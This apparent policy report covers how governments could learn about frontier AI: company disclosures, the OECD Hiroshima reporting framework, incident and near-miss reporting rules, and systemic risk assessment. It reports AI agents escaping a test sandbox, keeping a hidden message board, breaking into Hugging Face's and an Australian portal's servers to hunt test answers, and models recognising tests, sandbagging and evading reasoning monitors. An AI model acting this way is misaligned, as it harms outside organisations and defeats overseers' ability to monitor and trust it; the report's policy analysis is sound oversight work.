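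Estimates of the speed of progress also differ. In August, IFP reported that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. METR's later estimate of a doubling used internal company data. Progress may have sped up in the autumn, or the internal data may reflect something that public benchmarks miss, and a government without access to that data has no good way to tell which.

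IFP divides research ability into engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. The evidence on engineering is strong. On taste, IFP cites an Anthropic project in which AI models and two human researchers proposed and tested ideas for an open problem in AI safety, with five to seven days each. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. The result is striking, but it comes from one project with two human researchers, run by the company that makes the models. It does suggest that a government should ask for evidence on taste, because AISI says people still do that part of the job.

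### What IFP would have companies disclose

IFP wrote its report in response to an open letter from AI company employees, who had asked the US government to help build the tools to pace automated AI development. It lists five kinds of information that would help:

- general capabilities and the science behind them, including how internal systems perform on long and messy tasks;
- performance on AI research tasks, from debugging and chip design to setting the direction of a team;
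- each company's own automation, including the tasks it delegates, how often people review them, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones;
- risk management and incidents;
- the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution.

IFP's Recommendation 1 is that companies voluntarily publish such information, except for the most sensitive details. IFP points out that this was once normal, citing OpenAI's detailed description in 2020 of how it built and trained GPT-3. It thinks the commercial danger is manageable because the leading companies in the US and China probably already understand most of the industry-wide technical measures. Recommendation 2 is that Congress require transparency about risk management, incidents and model behaviour documents, and protect whistleblowers.

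IFP opposes a legal duty to publish the measures of capability and automation, so disclosing the information that governments most lack would remain voluntary. IFP calls company-level automation a matter of "extraordinary public interest", which seems to support a duty. It may oppose one because its criteria for any policy include not creating a regulator that could be misused. A duty to report confidentially to government would avoid some of the commercial cost of publication. It would require officials who can interpret the data, which is partly why IFP wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

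OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily disclosed informative figures. But OpenAI counted agent-days and Anthropic counted a share of research, so readers cannot tell from them which company has automated more. Either company could also stop publishing its figure once it became alarming.

### Models that only the company uses

California's SB 53 comes closest to a legal duty to report on internal models. Large developers send summaries of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law covers certain routes to such an incident, including a model evading its developer's control. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so developers can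 be more candid in them than in a system card.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as on METR's trend, they grow by nearly 80% between one quarterly summary and the next. An internal model three months ahead of anything the public can use would likewise have a horizon nearly 80% longer. A government that tested only public models would therefore be planning for less capable models than developers already have.

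The bigger weakness is that SB 53 requires a summary of the developer's assessments without specifying what an assessment must measure. IFP notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research. A developer could meet the summary requirement by carefully describing weapons risks and leave out the share of its research that AI leads.

Supervision is also worth reporting. Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents working at the same time on its internal platform, according to ai-monitor. Checking each agent for one minute a day would take 500 hours, a full day's work for more than 60 people. Companies therefore have to use automated monitors for most of this checking. A useful internal report would state what fraction of agent work a person sees and how often a person later finds something the monitors missed.

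Several bills in Congress would go further than current law, according to IFP's summary. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, much as California does. They would also have to explain publicly how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require what is effectively a capability report when an internal model is shown to be able to materially accelerate or automate AI research.

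However, the wording requires the model to have demonstrated this ability "when unprompted". A researcher who tells an agent to design an experiment has prompted it, so a literal reading could exclude most of the automation that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. If Congress wants to know about ordinary delegated research, it should probably drop those two words.

None of these laws or bills would by itself give foreign governments the information. California's summaries go to a state office and the federal ones would go to the Department of Commerce, so foreign governments would depend on what American officials chose to share.

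### The Hiroshima framework

One international reporting system for AI companies is already running. The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit, which led to a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a framework for organisations to report how they apply the code.

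The original form had 39 questions in seven sections: risk identification, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Organisations chose how much to write, and the OECD published their answers. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses the 20 available by September 2025.

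The fullest outside assessment is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which the Brookings Institution published in January 2026. It draws on the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. Nine reports came from Japan, seven from the United States, and the other eight from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. None came from China, although many notable models are built there. Eighteen of the organisations were large, but three had fewer than ten employees.

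Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the form gave the organisations a reason to work out who was responsible for what and to find gaps in their policies. The reports can also help a business customer choose between suppliers. These are good reasons to keep the framework, but these benefits do little to help a government find out what an unreleased model can do.

The answers were much too vague for that purpose. Many questions covered only whether an organisation does something, not how. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny tended to give short answers and link to their own documents, although they could have said the most. Links are a poor substitute for answers in a yearly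 report because the company can change the linked page at any time.

#### Are the answers comparable?

An official comparing two developers' safeguards would have had trouble finding matching answers. In the first round, thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight answered as developers, six answered as deployers (organisations that use or supply somebody else's model), and the rest took some other approach. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

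OECD's *From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency*, which supports the Hiroshima framework, likens the reports to the risk disclosures of large financial institutions and describes them as comparable, repeatable disclosures that governments can aggregate. This is better read as a goal than as a description of the first round of reports. Banks disclose capital and losses under rules that define each number, whereas the Hiroshima form did not require a common measure of what a model could do or how often a safeguard failed.

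Bogen and colleagues note that a company may resist stronger comparison between reports if it would expose gaps in its practices, and that participants objected when University of Tokyo researchers proposed scoring or ranking the reports. A voluntary system has to take such objections seriously because a company that dislikes the ranking can leave.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that its staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers or check whether they are true. Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports at least state which parts an outsider has audited, who did the audit and what they found.

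#### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version on 28 May 2026. According to OECD (2026), it is simpler and more structured, covers AI agents, and has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* describes how several questions now combine tick boxes with written explanations. The tick boxes fix part of the comparability problem, because readers can count how many organisations report a given practice.

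The OECD has so far analysed 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. Its paper *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, gives the first detailed results. Of the 31 reporting organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how their risk management covers agents over a system's lifetime. Only eight assess the whole system, including the tools, data, memory and other systems that an agent can reach.

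The count of eight is the most informative, because an agent's danger depends heavily on what it can access. A model that can open only a test folder can do much less damage than the same model with a company's passwords. Under the old form, a reader would have had to find this information in pages of prose. But the counts are a poor measure of quality. An organisation with a few internal research agents counts the same as one with agents in thousands of product releases, and a tick can mean either an afternoon's review or six months of testing.

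The new version is also meant to attract more small and medium-sized firms. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP, the online clothes shop Zalando and a preparatory school. Anthropic was not on the OECD's list.

Extending the framework to companies that buy AI models does little for frontier risk. A clothes shop cannot report on an unreleased model, and it usually knows less than the developer about the models it buys. Fifty more such reports would not fill the biggest gaps. They might help with systemic risk in the older, financial sense. If hospitals, banks and transport operators named the models they depend on and explained what they would do without them, a government could see where a single failure would spread. A better way to learn about capabilities would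 be to ask frontier developers a few fixed numerical questions. These could cover a time horizon, the share of research that AI leads, and how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one.

### What the scores can hide

Even a perfect form would depend on the tests, which are becoming less informative. A test is saturated when the best models all score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. The virology questions are nearing saturation. Once several models beat the experts, another high score does not show which model would most help someone build a weapon. METR has a similar problem with its human comparisons, because models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

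Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take up a lot of skilled people's time. Timing one skilled person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, the equivalent task would take nearly seven working weeks. METR would need to time many people on many such tasks to fit a curve, and by the time it finished, its results would describe an old model.

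Results also depend on how much effort goes into the test. AISI warned in July that officials and developers may underestimate a model's hacking ability if they rely on low-budget evaluations, and that they should always consider a result alongside the compute budget used to produce it, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, a model that breaks into a system on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and over 99% in fifty. A tester who made only one attempt would most likely record a failure.

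A developer that wanted a reassuring report could get one by testing the model with little compute. A team with only a week before launch and too few chips could do the same unintentionally. One fix is to report results at several compute budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the government knows that the test has not reached the model's limit and that a well-funded attacker might do better. This is harder for a small country's testing body, which may not be able to afford to repeat the largest test.

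The hardest problem is that models can recognise tests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. It could also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, so that both the capability and safeguard scores would look safer than they should.

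*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how AISI replayed a July test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have trained them to behave better, or they may have held back because they guessed it was a test. A report that gave only the attack rate could not distinguish between these explanations and would make the newer models look like a clear improvement.

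Developers could report how often a model mentions being tested, and separate the results of runs in which it does from those in which it doesn't. They could also compare its behaviour in tests with records of its real work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Both measures would help, but neither is conclusive. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and a developer that trained its models to stop mentioning tests would get a better-looking report even if the models still recognised them.

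## Reporting incidents and near misses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses on public models to measure what the agents could do without them (OpenAI, 2026).

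The first signs had appeared two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, but testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another. By 11 July, the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

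Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after that disclosure. The company connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, notified Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on 21 July. It also notified the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

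The early accounts badly understated the scale. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how the models had behaved. Their review, published on 26 August, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, instead of the one or two that people had assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A government relying on the first announcement would have underestimated the scale of the attack for five weeks.

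### What the laws required

Below, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or escapes its developer's control. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The unauthorised internet access in May was at least a near miss. The legal definitions are narrower and differ from one another.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline for first report | Who receives it | Duty to share it abroad |
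|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None outside the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | None outside the EU |
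| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
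| OECD common format | Actual harm, with a separate category for hazards that could plausibly cause it | None | Whoever runs the national system | None, but it makes reports compatible |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act that spring, after the governor had signed it. The act's duties begin in January 2027, so it did not apply to the breach. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes an earlier version of the act, which covered incidents with only a potential for serious harm. The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

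The European AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August, 13 days after OpenAI traced the breach. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can now demand documents, obtain access to models and require fixes. It can also fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that the unit with these powers has 36 people.

The OECD published its voluntary common format in February 2025. Its 29 fields, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts it, cover matters such as what happened, which system was involved and how severe the harm was. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* mentions alignment with the OECD format as an aim for a separate EU reporting duty, in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those that screen job applicants. Alignment could eventually make European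 reports easier to compare with others, but it would not create a way to share them.

#### Why California did not require a report

California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Most of SB 53's incident categories require actual harm, and the breach injured nobody. The closest fit is the category for a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls. But that category applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear whether they deceived OpenAI in the law's sense.

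The legislature deliberately narrowed the law. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Yet Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the legislature had also named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the catastrophic dangers that worried it. The breach involved both but did not trigger a report.

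Senator Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but since the breach they have publicly called for a stronger SB 53.

#### Why the EU's rules may miss the next one

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. If the agents had reached the internet and then given up, they would have harmed nobody, and OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also points out that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, so two companies could classify the same event differently. The Act might also not cover a breach driven entirely by a research model,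 because it has a gap for models that have not reached the market.

Neither California nor the EU required an independent investigation. The AI Office can now open its own inquiry but is not obliged to. GovAI notes that developers have no duty to routinely share the lessons with each other. METR and Redwood Research could investigate because OpenAI let them. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, even after their review and its own report.

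Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in July. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the EU Code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI had already told the public by then. A rule requiring companies to report near misses might have mattered much more. With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access of 26 May by 10 June, a month before the agents got into Hugging Face. Somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing, and the leaders of the July response might have read it.

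### Incidents that cross borders

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November, reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

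None of the rules in the table would have reliably got this news to the Australian government. California's threshold excludes minor effects. If the effects had been serious, the report would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento, which can pass it to the US federal government but has no duty to warn Australia. A report to the AI Office would have reached EU officials and perhaps national governments in Europe. Australia's data breach law places the duty to notify mainly on organisations that hold the data, which doesn't help if they haven't noticed the intruder.

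The three months run from the event to the notice, whereas a reporting deadline normally starts when the company discovers the event. OpenAI was still finding such cases long after they happened. Its July updates described agents that had used exposed credentials on other companies' services, and its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* became a running list with entries for July, August and September. Fortune counted 19 published cases of misbehaving OpenAI agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery has no effect until someone finds the incident, so a rule could also require developers to search their logs at fixed intervals for agents that reached outside systems.

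Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, a country where an aircraft accident happens must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. It leads the investigation, and the others can take part. For AI incidents, the developer's country would usually need to notify the country where the harm happened. The developer and its logs are likely to be in the United States, and the affected country may not know that an AI system caused the harm.

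#### How many countries could handle a report

Even if OpenAI had wanted to notify every affected government at once, many would have had no established office to receive the notice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the study in November. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, including the United States, Britain and Australia. Eight are upper-middle-income, including China and Brazil, and the other three are Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

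The researchers used public documents, with a cutoff of 31 August 2026, to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. A country in either of the top two tiers has what the study calls "relatively stable arrangements".

About a quarter of the countries, or around six, reached that level for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. To qualify, a country needed an official reporting channel, a formal duty to report, and a published record since 2024 of receiving or handling a specific AI incident. The study also found that fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for notifying others of risks across borders and holding joint exercises, compared with about two-thirds for setting standards.

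The true share of countries that cover near misses could be lower than one in four. A country could reach even the top tier without covering them, because an official response to an incident in a public database counted as an alternative. EU regulations counted separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one law could raise the ratings of three countries. The sample was chosen partly for the availability of public information, which probably left out countries with fewer measures in place. However, some governments may have confidential arrangements that a search of public documents would miss.

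Qiao and colleagues suggest a common set of reporting fields, named specialist contacts in each country, agreed criteria for escalating an incident, and deadlines for responding. They also recommend exercises. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran a disease outbreak exercise, Polaris II, to test how information and staff would move between countries. An AI exercise could start with a scenario as modest as the Medicare case. An American developer would find that its agent had entered a foreign government's portal, and officials would time how long the news took to reach the right person in that government.

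### Which near misses to report

GovAI's first two recommendations are that mandatory reporting should cover near misses, and that it should cover models during training, evaluation and internal use. Both would have applied to the events of May. The model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the trouble began while it was still in training.

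Most of GovAI's other proposals concern what happens after a report. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to keep specified data, plan how to fix the failure and show that they had carried out the plan, and other companies would learn from what happened. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general had to tell OpenAI to preserve its records after the breach. A standing rule on data retention would apply before anyone knew of an incident. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent to its developer. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to discover that the agents were its own, and a less forthcoming company might not have disclosed that discovery.

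METR has asked companies to do some of this voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would log incidents in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions and investigate the most serious in depth, including the agents' "motives". The Hugging Face case shows why the cause of an incident matters to a regulator. OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating, so the behaviour could recur in any later model trained the same way. If the agents had instead been following a human attacker's instructions, tighter access controls might have been the main remedy.

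#### The industry's alternative

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would keep most near misses out of mandatory reports. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which came out in May, before the breach, separates three activities that people often confuse:

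- Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary. Developers, researchers and governments exchange what they know about dangers before anything has gone badly wrong.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a defined threshold.
- Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage. The affected company leads it and brings in outside experts or government agencies when needed.

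Near misses and other early signs would generally go through the first channel. The Forum worries that a broad legal definition would send officials too many trivial reports, and that companies would share less with one another if anything they shared could trigger a legal duty. It also warns that a government can set up an inbox for reports without having anyone able to respond to them.

These warnings are sensible, especially the last, but the voluntary channel does not yet include governments. Since March 2025, Forum members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. They have so far piloted it only among themselves, and the Forum is still exploring sharing with governments. OpenAI could therefore report a near miss to five competitors and no government. The Forum reports that the agreement has led to concrete safety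 improvements but does not describe them, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. The agreement was already in force in May, when warning signs at OpenAI did not reach the right people within the company.

#### How low to set the threshold

Near misses are useful because they give safety researchers many more cases to learn from than harmful events do. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and distinguish them from hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm. According to figures they cite, fewer than 1% of safety events in hospitals cause serious injury and 82% cause none. They also give an estimate that near misses outnumber harmful events by 300 to one.

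The same ratio shows why regulators fear receiving more reports than they can handle. An authority that received 20 reports of harm a year would, at 300 to one, receive 6,000 reports of near misses. If all 36 people in the AI Office's unit shared them equally, each would have about 167 a year, or more than three a week, on top of their other work. A looser definition of a near miss could produce far more reports. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so internal agents set off one minor alarm a month, the company alone would generate about 1,000 reports a day.

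A high threshold avoids this, but in California it meant that the most serious known escape of AI agents produced no mandatory report. A better approach is to define reportable near misses by what the agent did, since nobody can measure harm that did not occur. Two triggers would cover most of the important cases from 2026: an agent gaining internet access that its developer had not allowed, and an agent entering another organisation's system without the owner's permission. Companies could keep minor alarms and failed attempts in their own logs, where an investigator could read them later.

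The first trigger is easy to game, because a developer could give its agents broad internet access and then have no unauthorised access to report. The second is harder to avoid, since OpenAI cannot give its agents permission to enter Hugging Face's servers. Fortune counted 19 cases, which suggests that the number of reports would be manageable, at least for now. But METR has documented dozens more across the major companies, and better monitoring would surely find others.

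The Forum's objection to rushed deadlines can also be met, because a first notice need not explain the cause of an incident. It only has to give Hugging Face, or Australia, enough information to start checking its own systems. Companies rarely know the cause within a few days, and OpenAI's first account of the breach differed greatly from the final one. The EU Code already requires reports in stages. After the initial report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

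### Protecting companies and staff who report

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an ambiguous landing instruction near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. Weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

American regulators responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations. It now receives around 100,000 reports a year. NASA's staff remove the names before anyone else uses the reports, and send out alerts about hazards. Someone who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify.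 Accidents must be reported separately, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates them.

NASA is a good recipient for the reports because it cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration can do both, and pilots did not trust it when it first tried to collect the reports itself. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability. This supports the Forum's case for a separate, voluntary channel for minor near misses, but not for confining that channel to the industry. Aviation's channel is publicly run, and its lessons reach competitors, regulators and researchers.

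An AI company has more to lose from reporting than a pilot does. Prosecutors, customers and shareholders could use its report as evidence, and the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its announcement. Kolt and colleagues proposed "safe harbors", or protection from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends piloting them. Existing rules offer a little protection. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

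A safe harbour could let a company escape the consequences of a reckless decision by reporting it early, so it should protect the report but not the conduct. Prosecutors could be barred from using the report as evidence but remain free to obtain server logs and interview staff. A company that reported late or withheld what it knew would lose the protection. Companies will still have little incentive to report unless the penalty for not reporting is substantial. California's maximum fine is $1 million, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for the same company.

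Aviation also takes reports from individuals, while most AI proposals depend on the company to report. That difference would have mattered at OpenAI in May, when one team saw what the agents were doing but the people who later needed to know did not. SB 53 protects employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but an engineer who found a few odd notes on a server in May probably would not have thought they qualified as either. A confidential channel for near misses would let that engineer report the notes without accusing anyone.

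## Turning reports into an assessment of systemic risk

A government that received all of these reports would know how many chips a developer has, how its models score on tests and what has gone wrong, but it would still have to work out what that means for its hospitals, banks and power grid. To do this, assessors identify the risks, describe how each could lead to harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with the level of risk they will tolerate. They then have to combine the risks from different developers and judge how much damage society could absorb. The official procedures cover the first four steps much better than the last two.

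### The EU's procedure

The fullest official procedure is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act in other ways. A developer that signs agrees to take four steps before it puts a new model on the EU market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks of the model and develops scenarios for each.
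2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating the probability and severity of that harm.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards or restricts the model, then repeats the assessment.

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of the public or of powerful decision-makers; and loss of human control over the model. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

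The safety margin allows for three ways an assessment can be too optimistic. The model may become more capable afterwards, the testers may have missed some of its abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size.

The developer sends its results to the AI Office in a Model Report, and can remove only what national security law requires. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check how the developer interpreted its scores. It must also explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Officials could watch for those conditions themselves. For example, if a developer argues that its model cannot complete a cyberattack without an expert's help, one attack completed by an amateur using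 the model would be a reason to reopen the assessment.

Developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines their reasoning. At the rate METR reported in November, time horizons more than triple in six months. Unscheduled updates therefore matter more than scheduled ones, but they happen only if the developer notices that its reasoning no longer holds.

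Under the enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce that risk. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

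These requests can establish whether a developer carried out an assessment, but judging its quality takes more people. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began. The chairs also wanted a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, because in their experience nobody at the Office had that job.

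### Identifying the risks

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) has a much longer list of systemic risks than the Code's four, compiled from academic writing. A search of three databases for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" or "societal impact" found 1,781 documents. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, settled their disagreements by discussion, and kept 86. From these the team drew 13 categories of risk and 50 sources, meaning conditions that contribute to a risk, such as opaque models or unclear responsibility.

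Five of the categories (control, warfare, security, information and democracy) roughly match the risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. The other eight are discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, irreversible change and the concentration of power. A developer might find some of these in its wider search. But the Code follows the AI Act's narrow definition of systemic risk, so a developer could leave out mass unemployment if cheaper, older models would cause it too.

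The taxonomy is a good checklist but a poor basis for calculation. Uuk and colleagues describe what academics have written about and do not judge whether any of the risks is plausible. They list the categories alphabetically, not by severity. Their search covered only publications in English, including some without peer review, and they based this first version on a rapid reading of the documents. The categories also overlap. "Warfare" is a kind of event, "governance" is a failure to respond to events, and "irreversible change" is a quality that many harms could have. A war that AI made worse could belong to all three, so an assessor who added up the categories' probabilities would count it three times.

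They observe that systemic harms tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source, which makes incident reports a poor way to detect them. If people gradually stop trusting what they read, for example, there may be no single event to report and no particular developer with a duty to report it.

Assessors cannot study every risk equally closely, so they need to rank them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this through a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see how others answered and revise their own. Its 272 experts considered 24 areas of risk and put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of them if current trends continue. With realistic countermeasures, the chance stayed above 10% for five areas: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the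 centralisation of power.

The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages. The study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so two experts could both answer 10% while imagining very different disasters.

### From a scenario to a number

Nobody can directly estimate the risk from a category as broad as "cyberattacks". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the category into nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Murray and Quarks work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. In one scenario, a gang of about ten criminals attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals the company's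 data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly damage if the attackers had no useful help from AI.

| Input | Best estimate | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Counts of ransomware groups, narrowed by target and method |
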